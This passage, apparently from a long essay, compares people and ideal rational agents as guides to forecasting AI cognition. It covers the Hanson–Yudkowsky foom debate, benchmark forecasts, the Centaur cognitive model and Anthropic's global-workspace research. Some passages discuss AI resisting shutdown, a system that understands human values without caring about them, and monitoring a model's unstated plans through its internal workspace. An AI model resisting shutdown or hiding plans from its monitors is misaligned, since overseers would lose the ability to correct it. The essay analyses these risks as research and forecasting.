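The history of computer vision also counts against the rule. Recognising objects used to be a standard example of a task that is easy for people and hard for machines. Then, around 2012, researchers trained deep networks on graphics processors, and performance improved dramatically. Narayanan points out that the scientific ideas behind those networks mostly dated from before Moravec's book. Inadequate hardware had held computer vision back, and a forecaster who looked only at how long ago vision evolved would not have known that.

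Narayanan also doubts that reasoning was ever easy for machines. Moravec had in mind programs such as STRIPS, which worked out how to stack blocks in the 1970s. These programs worked in small closed worlds with complete rules. They failed almost everywhere else because reasoning about ordinary life needs common sense, which is one of the things that supposedly come easily to people but not to machines.

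Narayanan would rather see people adapt to the technology they already know is coming than propose a better rule for predicting breakthroughs, because new abilities take a long time to spread. He does think it is useful to know that reasoning can be easy for AI in a closed domain and hard in an open one. He suggests that feedback may be one reason. A chess program can play millions of games and learn at once who won each one, but nobody can tell a system quickly and accurately which of a million legal arguments are good. If a lack of such feedback is the real limit, forecasters can check whether a new task offers it before machines have learned to do the task.

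### Hanson and Yudkowsky, fifteen years on

In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether a single AI project could suddenly become far more capable than the rest of the world put together. They called this "foom". The book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts and later exchanges.

Yudkowsky expected an AI that, like Omohundro's self-improving agent, would improve its own design, possibly within weeks or hours, and need little from anyone else. Hanson expected improvement to spread through an economy of machines and their owners. He thought advanced systems would depend on a vast stock of knowledge and skills that people had built up, and that emulations of human brains were slightly more likely than hand-coded AI to arrive first.

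*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review written when GPT-4 was a leading model, goes through the claims in the book. For each claim, the reviewer asks whether Yudkowsky's or Hanson's readers would have been more surprised by what happened next.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Better forecast, in the reviewer's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
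| Will AI or brain emulation come first? | Emulation, by a small margin | AI | Yudkowsky |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | Yes, once designs become standard | No | Hanson |
| Do improvements in one project help the others? | Yes | Not much | Hanson |
| Does progress depend heavily on computing power? | Yes | No, algorithms matter much more | Hanson |

The reviewer put Hanson slightly ahead overall. For a forecaster interested in how AI thinks, some of these results matter much more than others.

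The forecast about whether AIs could share thoughts is the most informative. Yudkowsky thought that if two AIs of the same design each saw an apple for the first time, they would form their own concepts of it and end up with thoughts "effectively written in a different language". Sharing has turned out to be much easier for engineers. They reuse one network's internal representations for other tasks, and they can adapt a language model to handle images. They can also average the weights of two image generators that started from the same network but received different further training, and get a working mixture of the two. The surprise was about the kind of mind AI turned out to be, although the evidence concerns what engineers can do with networks. The reviewer did not think any AI was yet enough of an agent to exchange thoughts on its own.

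The result on computing power mainly concerns speed and cost. Yudkowsky had estimated that a mind about as smart as a human could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even one from 1996. After 2012, AI improved largely because researchers ran old methods on far more hardware, and the computing power used in training doubled about every six months until 2020. Yudkowsky has since argued that this happened because researchers are not clever enough to find efficient designs. Nobody can refute that explanation yet, but it would not have helped a forecaster in 2008.

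Forecasts based on brain emulation used people as a guide most directly, because an emulation would copy a human brain. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* observes that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading, which makes Hanson's detailed predictions less relevant. They may still be correct about emulations, but he was wrong about which technology would arrive first, and so about which minds forecasters needed to understand.

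In another dispute that is still open, Yudkowsky thought a good enough design could do without most of what human civilisation has learned, while Hanson thought this knowledge was most of what makes people powerful. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go in days without studying any human games. Yudkowsky counted this as strong evidence for his side, but Hanson thought it was very weak evidence because his view had always allowed narrow tools to improve quickly. DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a war game in which players can't see the whole map, did need human games to get started, and language models need an enormous amount of human writing.

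The reviewer gave Hanson a fraction of a point here, provided language models turn out to matter more for future general intelligence than AlphaGo Zero does. Byrnes raised the same question when he warned that AI systems may come to owe less of their ability to imitating human writing. If later systems gain most of their ability from training on reward, Yudkowsky could still win this part of the argument.

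None of the claims in the table tests whether a very capable AI will behave like an ideal agent with a fixed goal, so the debate didn't discredit either man's view of AI goals. Yudkowsky's mistakes were mostly about what such a system would be made from and how much computing power it would need. Some of them didn't come from the rational-agent template, since he had based his views on computing power partly on how human brains evolved.

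### Knowing what people want, and wanting it

In one of Yudkowsky's essays, a man whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks a wish-granting machine to get her away from the middle of it. The machine throws her out, but he also wanted her alive and unhurt, along with many other things he hadn't thought to mention. Yudkowsky argued that human values are too complicated to fit into a short wish.

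Language models seem to handle wishes like this quite well. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) asked whether Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) should therefore think AI is easier to make safe than they previously thought.

Matthew Barnett's argument depends on separating three abilities. A system might understand what people value but lie about it or stay silent. It might reliably tell people, when asked, which outcomes are good or bad. Or it might want the good outcomes. He agrees that MIRI always expected an advanced AI to understand human values and thought it would be hard to make it care about them. But he thinks MIRI also expected trouble with the second ability, which it called *value identification*. This meant producing something that ranks outcomes as a person would and that engineers could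 use as the system's goal.

Barnett has evidence for this. In 2016 Nate Soares wrote that safely extracting human preferences from a model of a person would be "no easy task". In a talk the next year, Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called the scene "pretty realistic" as fictional portrayals of AI go. Barnett argues that GPT-4 could already judge outcomes about as well as an average person, and that it generally did what he meant and not what he literally said. He concludes that one of the two difficulties was smaller than MIRI expected.

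Soares, Yudkowsky and their colleague Rob Bensinger replied that their argument had always been about what a system wants, a point they sum up with the slogan "the genie knows but doesn't care". Soares did not recall people arguing that an AI would find human values hard to grasp. He remembered them assuming that it could work those values out by reading Wikipedia and watching some humans, and thinking that the difficult part was making it care.

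Barnett went back to the essay the slogan comes from. The genie in that essay cares about the goal its programmers gave it and pursues that goal exactly, but it doesn't care what they meant. Barnett reads the essay as assuming that writing down the right goal is hard, and he thinks language models have made that problem easier.

Another reply depends on what "values" means. If human values are what people report when asked, GPT-4 can report them too. But if they are what people would want if they knew far more and had thought for far longer, nobody knows whether GPT-4 can identify them. Barnett considers this standard too high, because the essay about the burning building concerned the judgements an ordinary person would make, which are already in that person's head.

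Barnett is right that language models don't fit the scenario many people had in mind around 2015, in which programmers give an AI a precise goal and it follows that goal into disaster. This prediction about the kind of mind failed mainly because it was wrong about how developers would give a system its goal. An ideal agent could also learn its goal from data. Barnett says he is not claiming that GPT-4 cares about human values.

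A model can judge ordinary outcomes well and still provide a poor goal for a powerful system. If GPT-4 agreed with people about 999 out of every 1,000 plans, it would be good enough for a user who wants a second opinion. But a system that searches through a billion plans for the one GPT-4 rates highest is quite likely to find one that GPT-4 is wrong about. Alignment researchers had discussed this problem for years, and good answers to ordinary ethical questions do little to settle it.

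The exchange did reveal a mistake about the order in which AI would gain abilities. Bensinger has said that neither he nor Yudkowsky expected AI to use language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people at general science. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised another commenter's line that controlling the Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". A forecaster who believed this would have expected the first fluent machine to be nearly able to take over the world. Barnett suspects that this belief explains why MIRI worried so much about value identification. If machines learned to understand English just before they became dangerous, nobody would have time to use that ability to make them safe.

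### Test scores that arrived early

Forecasts of test scores are much easier to grade, because they come with a number and a date. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group set up a prize contest for professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind. They had to predict the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by the end of June 2022. One was MATH, a set of math competition problems, on which the best score at the time was 6.9 percent.

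*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported that forecasters had predicted a top score of 12.7 percent on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The actual figure was 50.3 percent, about the level they had expected for 2025. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, they had predicted 57.1 percent and the best system scored about 68. They had considered scores this high very unlikely on both tests.

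They were not unusually careless, since others also underestimated progress on MATH. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, around 2,500 dollars to predict the MATH score for 2026. By June 2022, the score had already reached about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026. When Steinhardt's group released the dataset, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond any AI.

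Progress was slower than the forecasters expected on another benchmark, which tested whether systems could recognise small pictures altered to fool them. Someone with a human student in mind would not expect a machine to learn competition mathematics so quickly and still have such trouble with doctored pictures. Together, the two results give some evidence about what kind of mind these systems have. The MATH score alone showed only that progress was faster than expected, because the forecasters predicted how many problems a system would solve, not how it would solve them.

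By June 2023 the record on MATH was 69.6 percent, and forecasters had mostly caught up. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) ranked his own forecasts about level with those of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, followed by those of AI experts and then those of superforecasters, people with excellent records on questions of all kinds.

The experts and most of the superforecasters in that comparison came from a 169-person tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. By the middle of 2025, 38 of its shorter-term questions, on subjects from AI to nuclear war, had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters did equally well overall. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reported that participants,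 especially superforecasters, underestimated progress in AI.

Forecasts for 2025 underestimated AI less than earlier ones did. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared survey forecasts with results on several benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40 percent and the result was 40.7 percent. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60 percent and the result was 72.6 percent. Forecasters missed by more on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 percent to 24 percent, while the survey was still open, so some respondents had that result to guide their FrontierMath forecasts.

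In 2026 scores rose faster again on tests that researchers had designed to be hard for AI. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a set of interactive environments that people can solve completely. The best AI system scored 0.5 percent when the test came out in March. In September the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that the model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the information in the model's context.

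The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of that benchmark, also rose, from about 5 percent in July 2025 to 97.6 percent in September 2026, according to the technology outlet QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The later score was on a corrected and slightly smaller set of problems.

A steep rise in AI scores shows that a forecast was wrong only if the forecast was for a smaller rise. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked a panel of experts to predict AI progress. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) reports that recent scores suggest the panel's median expert is substantially underestimating it.

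These surprises concern speed, but ARC-AGI-3 also bears on Moravec's paradox. Its environments were easy for people and almost impossible for machines in March, but six months later a machine could handle most of them. A list of things only people can do may describe current systems accurately and still be a poor guide to the next ones. The mathematics results don't refute Narayanan, because his doubts concern open-ended work such as law and scientific research, not problems whose answers a computer can check.

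### Grading with hindsight

People who interpret old forecasts already know the result. Yudkowsky has said that he argued against Hanson that people have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", and that GPT-3 proved him right because a simple network turned out to have broad abilities. The reviewer who graded their debate searched the whole book for "car" and "cortex" and could not find the argument. Yudkowsky does say in the book that an AI able to do biology research as people do would be able to learn many other jobs. He was predicting broad abilities, which a very complicated system could also have.

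One reader of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* thought the reviewer had interpreted Hanson's predictions in ways Hanson would not have accepted. Another reader compared the skill of writing things that later look like correct predictions to astrology. Davis remembered thinking in 1979 that Hofstadter's guess about chess was far-fetched, but admitted that hindsight might be deceiving him.

Even careful modern surveys can have problems with wording. *Introducing LEAP*, which presents the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, reported that the experts gave a slow-progress scenario a 28 percent chance. A reader pointed out that the survey had asked which of three scenarios would best match reality. An expert could choose the closest scenario while thinking that none of them would happen as described. The institute agreed to correct the summary.

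The choice of which forecasts to grade also matters. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* collects examples from Yudkowsky's career that count against him, because its author thought newcomers only heard about his successes. That is a reasonable purpose, but a success rate can't be calculated from a list of failures. The reviewer of the debate with Hanson tried to avoid this problem by grading only one book.

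Exact numbers prevent most arguments about wording, but they can still mislead. The 50.3 percent result on MATH came out on the day the forecasting contest ended, and the record until then was about 7 percent. If the contest had ended a day earlier, the prediction of 12.7 percent would have looked slightly too optimistic.

Hanson guarded against hindsight by using only theories that had already made successful predictions, because people can't reliably tell whether a theory explains the past or was fitted to it afterwards. The reviewer thinks this worked well for him. Ordinary economics led him to expect that AI designs would become standard and that improvements would spread between projects, and both happened. But those predictions were about the AI industry. Neither the human template nor the ideal agent has a comparable record of predicting how an advanced AI will think, so a forecaster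 who followed Hanson's rule strictly could say very little about it.

Steinhardt took a more practical approach in his 2023 forecasts by publishing his reasons along with his numbers, so that he could later check whether he had been right for the right reasons. On MMLU he had expected most of the improvement to come from larger general-purpose models, and it did. On MATH he had listed several likely sources of improvement, and most of them appeared, but he had forgotten that larger models would also learn from more data. Someone forecasting that an AI will resist shutdown could also give a reason, such as that people want to live, or that a system that is switched off can't finish its task. If the system resisted only when it had a task to finish, the forecaster would know which template had led to the better prediction.

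## Experiments comparing language models with people

Some forecasters predict how advanced AI will think by using people as a guide. Researchers can check the reasoning behind these predictions by giving people and language models the same task and comparing the results. But a person and a model can give the same answer for different reasons, so some researchers also examine the models' internal workings.

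### Why predicting text might produce human habits

During pretraining, a network can lower its loss by learning people's mistakes as well as their knowledge. In one well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost 1.10 dollars together, and the bat costs 1 dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Suppose 60 percent of the answers in the training text are "10 cents" and the rest are "5 cents". A network that gives these answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of

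−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.67

A network that is 99 percent sure of the right answer does much worse:

−0.6 ln 0.01 − 0.4 ln 0.99 ≈ 2.77

Pretraining therefore favours a network that makes the mistake as often as people do.

Rewarding correct answers has the opposite effect. If only "5 cents" earns a reward, training makes "10 cents" rarer, however common it was in the original text. So we should expect rewards to remove human errors first on tasks with checkable answers. They may never remove a harmless quirk, such as preferring the first of two equally good restaurants. Rewards based on human ratings could even strengthen a bias that the raters share.

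Some evidence supports the first half of this account. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which chatbots showed biases similar to people's. Those studies predate most models that reason at length before answering. If a newer model avoids the same biases, training on reward may be the reason, or the model may have read the puzzles and their solutions. Researchers who compare a model before and after its training on reward would therefore need newly written puzzles.

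Pretraining that goes on long enough can also make a model less like a person. People read more slowly when a word surprises them. *Language Is Not All You Need* (Tenenbaum, 2026) describes work showing that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, can predict these delays, along with activity in the brain's language areas. But models now predict the next word far more accurately than people can. Oh and Linzen (2026) attribute this to more training data, better long-term memory for that data and better short-term memory. For example, a reader may have forgotten a minor character who returns after thirty pages, while a model with all thirty pages in its context has not. Such a model is a worse guide to what will surprise the reader, even though it predicts the book better.

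### A model trained on ten million choices

The largest attempt to make a language model behave like people is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and collected data from 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people had made about 10.7 million choices. They rewrote each person's session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw, each choice and its result. In one experiment, people saw trees that differed in how leafy and branchy they were, and had to learn which kind grew best in each of two gardens.

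The researchers then trained Llama to predict the choices. They left the original network unchanged and added a set of adjustable values 0.15 percent of its size. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor. They calculated the loss only on the participants' choices, so they did not train Centaur to predict the instructions.

Centaur was tested on people who were left out of its training data, and then on experiments that were also left out. The table shows the average loss in four of these tests. The number in brackets is the probability a model would have to assign to the person's actual choice to get that loss.

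| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New people, familiar experiments** | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
| **A familiar experiment with a new story** | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| **A game with three options, after training on similar games with two** | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| **Logical reasoning, a subject left out of training** | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | None available |

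Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments. The specialised models were at a disadvantage, though, because each used the same parameter values for everyone, whereas psychologists usually fit such a model to each person separately.

The results for ordinary Llama are the most useful for understanding what human text teaches a model. Without any training on these experiments, Llama predicted people's choices almost as well as models that psychologists had built for particular tasks, so it had evidently learned something about how people choose. But a small amount of further training on actual choices improved its predictions considerably, which shows that it still had a lot to learn.

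Binz and colleagues also let Centaur play some of the games by itself. In a game about choosing between two slot machines, it scored 54.1 points on average and people scored 52.8. Unlike many language models, Centaur also tried the less familiar machine to learn more about it, and did so about as often as people do. In a separate test, it predicted people's moves in economic games 64 percent of the time but an artificial player's moves only 35 percent of the time, so what it learned was fairly specific to people.

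### Predicting a person's next choice and acting like one

A program can predict someone's choices very well without being able to make similar choices itself. Suppose a person plays two slot machines for 100 rounds, and the better machine changes halfway through. The person sticks with the first machine until round 55, then switches to the second for good. A program that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right in 98 of the 99 rounds after the first. But if the program plays the game itself, it will never switch machines.

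In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested whether Centaur has this weakness. In a game like the one above, Centaur predicted a simulated player's choices better than ordinary Llama did. When Centaur played by itself, it adapted to the change of machine less well than Llama did, and in some runs it never adapted. The simulated player was a simple learning program, so this part of the study doesn't compare Centaur with people directly.

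Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on the same kind of slot-machine game in which Binz and colleagues had found that it played like people. People explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, because they will have time to use what they learn. Centaur did not reproduce this difference. Both results may be correct, because the two groups measured different things. Centaur can earn about as many points as people overall without changing its play in the same way as the end approaches.

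The last part used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Centaur had not seen in training. People have to work out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. Centaur made many more errors than people. It kept using old rules after they stopped working, and it also abandoned rules that still worked.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, looked at how Centaur makes its predictions. They took the four tasks on which it had done best and changed the text it received:

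- **No instructions.** They deleted the explanation of the task but kept the record of what the person saw and did.
- **Choices only.** They deleted everything except the sequence of keys the person pressed.
- **Misleading instructions.** They replaced the explanation with an order to answer "J" every time.

Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks when it was given no instructions or misleading ones. It beat them on two tasks when it was given only people's earlier choices. It did best with the original text, so it was using some of the information that Liu and Ding removed. But sequences of key presses also contain patterns, such as a habit of alternating between keys, and these seem to have been enough for much of Centaur's success.

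Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions. That Centaur ignored the misleading order to press J every time is weak evidence for this. Centaur was given a record of a person who had not pressed J every time, and its task was to predict that person's next key. A human observer trying to do the same would soon ignore the order too.

*Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) argues that people do different tasks in a memory experiment and a gambling experiment, while Centaur always does the same one, which is to continue a story about somebody in an experiment. The paper accepts that Centaur may become very good at continuing such stories, but denies that this is a step towards a general theory of how people think.

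Centaur's memory is also much better than a person's. Most people can repeat a list of about seven digits. In tests by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, summarised in lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, Centaur perfectly recalled lists of up to 64 digits. When it failed, it lost the whole list, whereas a person would usually remember part of it. Binz and colleagues had shown that Centaur predicts human answers well, but only on lists of the lengths that people had tried.

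Nobody has yet tested people on the task Centaur performs, which is predicting other people's responses from transcripts. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) discusses an experiment in which people must quickly press a key for some signals and hold back for others. Centaur was given transcripts of 463 people doing this, with about 150,000 attempts in total. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to give people most of those transcripts to study and then ask them to complete the rest. People might do this badly, even though the transcripts describe people, because predicting a stranger's reactions from text is very different from reacting to a signal.

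### Does similar behaviour mean a similar mechanism?

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, argue that Centaur's proponents commit an *ascription fallacy*, because they see a machine behave like a person and conclude that it uses the process that explains the behaviour in people. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to match human choices, so we should expect a close match, and many different mechanisms could produce it.

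Da Pelo and colleagues focus on the two-step task, a game in which the player first chooses between two rockets. Each rocket flies to its usual planet 70 percent of the time and to the other planet 30 percent of the time. On the planet, the player chooses one of two aliens, who may hand over treasure. If a rocket goes to its less usual planet and the player finds treasure there, a player who repeats what worked will choose the same rocket again, while one who thinks about where the rockets go will choose the other, because it is more likely to reach that planet. Some people mostly use the first strategy, some mostly use the second, and others mix the two. Centaur's own games show a similar spread.

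To judge whether Centaur does this in the way people do, Da Pelo and colleagues list four features of the human process and give Centaur one mark or none for each:

| Feature | Weight | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adjusts its estimates after every reward** | 1/3 | 0 | The network doesn't change during the game |
| **Calculates a rocket's value from where it leads** | 1/3 | 0 | Nothing in its design does this calculation explicitly |
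| **Remembers the first choice until the result** | 1/6 | 1 | The whole game is in its context |
| **Can hold only a few things in mind** | 1/6 | 0 | Its context holds far more than the three or four items that people manage |

This gives Centaur 0.17 out of 1 for structure. It gets 0.37 for generality, since it can't see or move, and 0.96 for matching human performance. Structure counts for half of the total, so the overall score is

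0.5 × 0.17 + 0.25 × 0.37 + 0.25 × 0.96 ≈ 0.42

When Da Pelo and colleagues varied the weights by 30 percent, the total stayed between 0.32 and 0.51.

The marks are uncertain, even though they are given as decimals. A network whose weights are fixed can still adjust its predictions as new results appear in its context, and this may have the same effect as adjusting an estimate after every reward. Centaur might also have learned to represent where each rocket leads, even though nobody designed it to. Da Pelo and colleagues did not examine the network's internals to check. The zero for memory limits is better supported, because it agrees with the tests on long lists.

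They also tried to show that Centaur's performance is not exceptional. They gave five general-purpose models a file describing the two-step task and measured how well the models' choices matched 300 human decisions. The best of them, Llama 4 Maverick, had an estimated loss of 0.54 and the worst, DeepSeek-R1, had 0.58, compared with 0.51 for Centaur. But the file included the result of the current round, which a human player learns only after choosing. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed this information, the loss for Llama 4 Maverick rose to 0.669, close to the 0.693 expected from guessing between two options. The general-purpose models could hardly predict people's choices without information that the people lacked, so this experiment doesn't show that the models rival Centaur.

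Even without that experiment, the program that always predicts a repeat shows that good predictions can come from a process quite unlike the person's. This difference matters most to a forecaster when a system encounters something new. Centaur did well with a new story about the same game, but badly on the card-sorting test and long lists.

### Strange intelligence

Ordinary language models also combine strengths and weaknesses that rarely go together in people. Tenenbaum gives two examples. In December 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored as well as the top 0.1 percent of American high school students on the AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, but it couldn't play tic-tac-toe successfully. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 answered every AIME question correctly but scored less than 75 percent on a contest for children in third and fourth grade.

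The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes more of these failures in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are small. He has 190 kiwis, whatever their size. Every model the researchers tested did substantially worse on these problems than on the originals. Some schoolchildren would also subtract the five, but we would not expect that from someone who can win a mathematics contest.

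Mitchell also explains why good test scores can be misleading. One network identified cancerous skin lesions very accurately, partly by detecting rulers, which doctors had included more often in photographs of malignant lesions. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, which suggests that the earlier problems were in its training data. People who design tests for humans assume that no test-taker has memorised much of the internet. Similarly, psychologists who study babies and animals can't assume that a correct response has the usual human cause. They spend years learning to design controls that rule out other causes, and Mitchell thinks AI researchers should do the same.

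In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) use the term *strange intelligence* for what these examples have in common. They contrast it with *familiar intelligence*, which has a pattern of strengths and weaknesses that we recognise from people. A strange intelligence has some other pattern, and may combine insights that no person would have with mistakes that few people would make. They expect AI to be strange, and they see no good way to place it above or below people on a single scale.

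Any overall score depends on how much each ability counts, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that no choice of weights is uniquely correct. Suppose a model scores 95 in mathematics and 40 in practical reasoning, while a person scores 60 and 80. The model comes out ahead, 78.5 to 66, if mathematics counts for 70 percent of the total, but the person comes out ahead, 74 to 56.5, if it counts for 30 percent. Humans look like a natural standard only because we chose the tasks. We are very bad at detecting electric fields in water, for example, and we can function only in a tiny part of the universe.

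A silly mistake doesn't prove that an AI system lacks general intelligence, because even a very capable strange intelligence would make some. An excellent score on one kind of test also doesn't show that the system can do anything else. We can often infer one of a person's skills from another. An employer who hires a good accountant doesn't need to check that she can count the chairs in a room, but might need to check this with an AI system that is good at accounting.

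The idea does little to help predict particular mistakes, and lists of known mistakes go out of date quickly, as the rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores shows. A forecaster can be more confident that the next system will have odd weaknesses than that it will have the same ones.

Tenenbaum thinks the oddness comes from how language models learn. In his view, animals are born with brains built to model the world, predict the results of their actions and choose actions likely to achieve their goals. Even a mouse does this, without language or a vast amount of data. People then use language to build much richer models. A language model starts with only a simple way of learning patterns, and its developers hope that everything else will emerge from enough text, so Tenenbaum is not surprised that the result is uneven.

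His account complicates the choice between people and ideal rational agents as guides, because he traces this animal architecture back to the ideal rational agent. If he is right, people resemble that agent more than language models do, and an AI with a more human-like design might also be more rational. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued instead that a network has to learn a model of the world, including people's hopes and motivations, to predict text well. He also says that current models generalise dramatically worse than people, so he doesn't think text prediction has produced anything like a human learner yet.

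### Whose personality is it?

When a chatbot takes a personality test, its answers mainly describe the persona its developers shaped in post-training, whereas a person's answers describe that person. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted the result of this training to be "helpful, honest, and harmless". If a chatbot describes itself as patient and curious, its answers may mostly reflect what its developers rewarded.

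The same network can also write as other characters. If a user asks for a story about a jealous composer, it can write jealous dialogue and still have its usual manner in the next conversation. This range is easier to measure in Centaur, which reproduced several human strategies in the two-step task, in the proportions in which people use them. No single participant does that, so in this respect Centaur resembles a population more than a person.

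Some scholars go further and say we shouldn't think of language models as individuals at all. Mitchell reports their view that these models are a cultural technology, like writing, libraries or markets, which gives people access to what others have learned. On this view, asking whether a language model thinks like a person is a bit like asking whether a library does. But developers increasingly train models to write plans and carry them out, which a library doesn't do. The comparison therefore fits an agent that works alone for a day less well than a chatbot that answers questions.

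Emotions raise the same difficulty. To write a convincing scene about a frightened child, a model must keep track of who is afraid and what frightened people do, so it needs some internal representation of fear. That representation may not affect the model's own decisions. To find out, researchers could locate the pattern of activity that goes with fear in stories, strengthen it while the model is doing something unrelated, such as booking flights, and see whether the model becomes more cautious. If it did, a forecaster could use what we know about frightened people to predict some of the model's choices. If only its descriptions of fear changed, that knowledge would mainly help to predict its stories.

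### Brain scans

Binz and colleagues compared Centaur's internal activity with activity in the human brain. They used brain scans of 94 people who had each made 300 choices in the two-step task, and gave Centaur the same games. They then tested how well a simple statistical model could predict activity in each region of a person's brain from Centaur's internal activity. The predictions were better than those based on ordinary Llama's activity, even though Centaur's training had included no brain data. Da Pelo and colleagues report that the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity peaked at about 0.37, which accounts for roughly 14 percent of the variation.

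A second comparison used brain scans of five people, taken while each read 1,000 short sentences. The extra training improved the correlation by only 0.007 (95 percent confidence interval 0.0002 to 0.013). Binz and colleagues mainly wanted to check that training on experiments had not made Centaur worse at this task, and it had not. The result is very weak evidence that the training made Centaur more like a brain.

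Da Pelo and colleagues think such correlations are easy to get. They asked general-purpose models to invent activity levels for 14 brain regions at each step of the game, and the average correlation with real scans was between 0.86 and 0.93. But they had given the models an example of typical levels. Some regions are more active than others throughout the game, so a model that copied the example every time would get a high correlation without predicting anything about a particular decision. They acknowledge this, and say that their figures aren't comparable with Centaur's. Their experiment is a reason to distrust one way of measuring similarity, but Binz and colleagues used a different one.

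### A "workspace" inside Claude

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic compared a language model with a theory of the brain called the *global neuronal workspace* theory. We are unaware of most of what our brains do. Someone walking through a town keeps their balance and recognises faces without deliberate effort. But a small part of the brain's activity becomes available to many other processes at once. If the person remembers that they have run out of milk, they can say so, keep it in mind and change their route to pass a shop. According to the theory, this wide availability is what makes a thought conscious.

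In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) claim that language models contain something similar. They report that part of the activity in a band of middle layers represents things the model can put into words. This part is called the *J-space* after the Jacobian, the mathematical tool they used to find it. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a system would change if each input changed slightly. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explanation of the work for programmers, calls the technique the Jacobian lens.

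Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) notes that people can describe their conscious thoughts, control them and use them to reason deliberately. If a model can do the same with only a small part of its activity, it divides up its work in a similar way to the brain. This similarity would be more informative than a match in test scores, because it concerns how the system produces its answers.

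It could also be useful in practice, because researchers can't fully trust a model's written reasoning. If the model's deliberate reasoning has to pass through a part of the network that researchers can translate into words, they may be able to notice a plan that the model hasn't written down. They could rely on this less if much of the model's important processing happens elsewhere, just as people have many habits and motives that they can't report.

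At least two explanations could account for a workspace in a language model, and they lead to different forecasts. The model may have learned it from human writing, which is full of people reporting and discussing their thoughts. In that case, the workspace might become less important as reward plays a larger part in training. Alternatively, any system that combines many specialised processes may need a shared place to exchange results. Future systems should then have something similar however developers train them. Researchers could test the second explanation by looking for a workspace in a capable network that had never learned from human text.

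The brain and the model also differ in ways that could matter. In the brain theory, signals travelling back and forth between distant regions sustain activity in the workspace. A language model has only the narrower loop of reading back what it has written. The human workspace also holds very little at once, which is one reason people lose track of complicated arguments. A model can consult thousands of words of its own notes, so a forecaster can't assume it will have the same trouble.

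Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the scientists who developed the theory, examined the claim at Anthropic's invitation in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They write that they exchanged questions with Jack Lindsey at Anthropic in May and June 2026, while the research was still under way. Some of the later findings were partly a response to their questions. This probably improved the research, but it also means their commentary isn't an independent replication.

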